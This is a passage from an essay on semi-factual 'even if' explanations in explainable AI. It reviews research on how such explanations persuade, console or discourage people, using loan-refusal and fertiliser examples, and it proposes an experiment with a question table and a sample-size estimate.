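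Preferring an explanation with a reason is sensible if the reason is true, but the participants had no way to check. They would presumably have liked "because of your age" just as much if the model ignored age. Each percentage also covers 240 choices by only 15 people. Someone who likes longer explanations will tend to choose them every time, so the results are less certain than 240 independent choices would be. One could test whether the hidden feature improves people's causal beliefs by asking them whether the bank would have lent Mark $65,000 with a lower credit rating, or $70,000 with a higher one.

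### Persuasion and consolation

An explanation can change what people do even if it teaches them little about the model. Byrne reports that people blame the victim of an attack less, and the attacker more, when a lawyer suggests that the attack would have happened even if the victim had behaved differently. Blame shifts towards the victim when the lawyer suggests that different behaviour would have prevented the attack. Either suggestion could be misleading, and a lawyer can choose which one to make.

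Similarly, many semi-factuals are usually true of a refused loan application, and the lender chooses which ones the customer hears. The lender could truthfully say "Even if you had doubled your income, we would have refused" without mentioning that the refusal was based on the customer's postcode.

Semi-factuals can also discourage people from acting. As evidence, Aryal and Keane cite research published in 2008 by the psychologist David Green. His participants decided how much research money to give to genetically modified crops, and a single dissuasive argument eliminated the effect of the persuasive ones. A second experiment confirmed that the force of a dissuasive argument depends on the causal routes people have in mind. If they believe an action helps by two separate routes, an argument that blocks one leaves the other open. A farmer who knows that nitrogen also raises the protein in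 wheat, unlike one who thinks only of yield, has a reason to keep using it even if more of it would not increase the yield.

Using an "even if" explanation to dissuade people from making a change is fine if the change really is pointless, but it does harm if the change would have helped in combination with another. For example, a smaller loan would have helped Mary if her credit rating had also improved.

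Kenny and Huang also worry that, when an application is refused, "even if" explanations can make the applicant's position look hopeless and so persuade people to accept a decision that they might have challenged or reversed. None of the studies described here measured hopelessness, but the painkiller study measured some related feelings. Students who completed an "even if" sentence expected to feel slightly less bad about the race than those who completed neither sentence, 6.68 against 7.30 on the nine-point scale. Learning that the other drug had the same side effects lowered regret about the decision from 5.73 to 4.08. Neither reliably affected self-blame.

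So these thoughts console people, at least about an event that is over. Whether that is good depends on whether they can still improve what happens next. Byrne's review describes research in which people who imagined how a puzzle could have gone better persisted longer and did better on the next one than people who imagined how it could have gone worse. Imagining a better outcome makes people feel worse but helps them prepare. If semi-factuals make people less likely to imagine a better outcome, a refused loan applicant may feel better but do less to improve the next application. Nobody appears to have tested this with loans.

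Kenny and Huang respond by using semi-factuals mainly for favourable decisions, where nobody has to be persuaded to accept bad news. They add that this can help customers against the lender's interests, since a bank has little reason to tell them that it would have accepted half the down-payment. People rated semi-factuals as more useful for approved loans, which supports the first part of this reply.

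Restricting semi-factuals to favourable outcomes removes the pressure to accept a refusal, but people can still draw conclusions that are too broad. One of Kenny and Huang's examples is "Even if you triple your loan amount, it will still be accepted". A lender might be happy to pass that on, because it earns interest on the larger loan. The sentence is about the bank's decision, but a customer could easily hear it as an assurance that the repayments would be affordable.

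### An experiment with the farm

None of these experiments tests whether people who learn that a feature has no causal effect in one case conclude that it has none in any case. The 2022 forgery study comes closest, but it used alterfactuals and many examples. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual with causal explanations in smart environments such as offices. Its user study had 17 participants and included no semi-factuals.

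The acid field and the neighbour's field would make a suitable test, because the farmer's sentence is true of both. Participants would learn that a farmer applies 120 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and harvests 5 tonnes. One group would get no explanation. A second would read "even if you doubled your fertiliser use, your yield would not increase". A third would read the same sentence with "because your soil is too acid" added, and a fourth would read "if you had halved your fertiliser use, your yield would have fallen". Everyone would then answer these questions, with "can't tell" as one of the options:

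| Question | Acid field | Neighbour's field | Best answer from the bare semi-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen to the yield with 240 kilograms? | No change | No change | It would not increase |
| With 180 kilograms? | No change | No change | It would probably not increase |
| With 60 kilograms? | It would fall | No change | Can't tell |
| If the farmer limed the soil, would doubling the nitrogen then help? | Yes | No | Can't tell |
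| Would doubling the nitrogen help on a farm in another district? | Depends on the farm | Depends on the farm | Can't tell |

The first question checks that people have understood the sentence. The second tests whether they extend it to smaller increases, as the scale behind "even" suggests they should. The third tests the same for decreases, and the last two for other conditions and other farms. A person who answers "no change" to the third question but "can't tell" to the last has generalised across amounts but not across cases. A single rating of causal importance could not show this difference.

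Some people will say that halving is harmless whatever they read, so the experiment has to compare the second group's answers with the first group's. If 30% of people call it harmless without an explanation and 45% do after reading the semi-factual, the experiment would need about 160 people in each group to detect the difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), and a study of 15 people would probably miss it.

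Most people already believe that crops need fertiliser, which may stop them from generalising. Half of the participants could therefore read about an invented soil additive with the same effects on yield. Mertes and colleagues chose forged documents for much the same reason. If people overgeneralise about the additive but not about fertiliser, the suppositional theory could readily explain the difference, because people have beliefs about fertiliser to draw on when they imagine using less of it.

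Finally, participants could choose an amount of nitrogen for the next season and be paid according to the farm's profit. A coin toss would assign each participant one of the two fields. The best choice would be close to 100 kilograms on the acid field, where cutting the amount to 60 would lose 1.2 tonnes per hectare, and none on the neighbour's field. The bare semi-factual gives no information about which field a participant has, so if the people who read it choose much less nitrogen than the people who read nothing, they have taken it to cover amounts that it does not mention. Comparing the second group's choices with the third's would show whether naming the acid soil prevents this mistake or people merely like being told about it.
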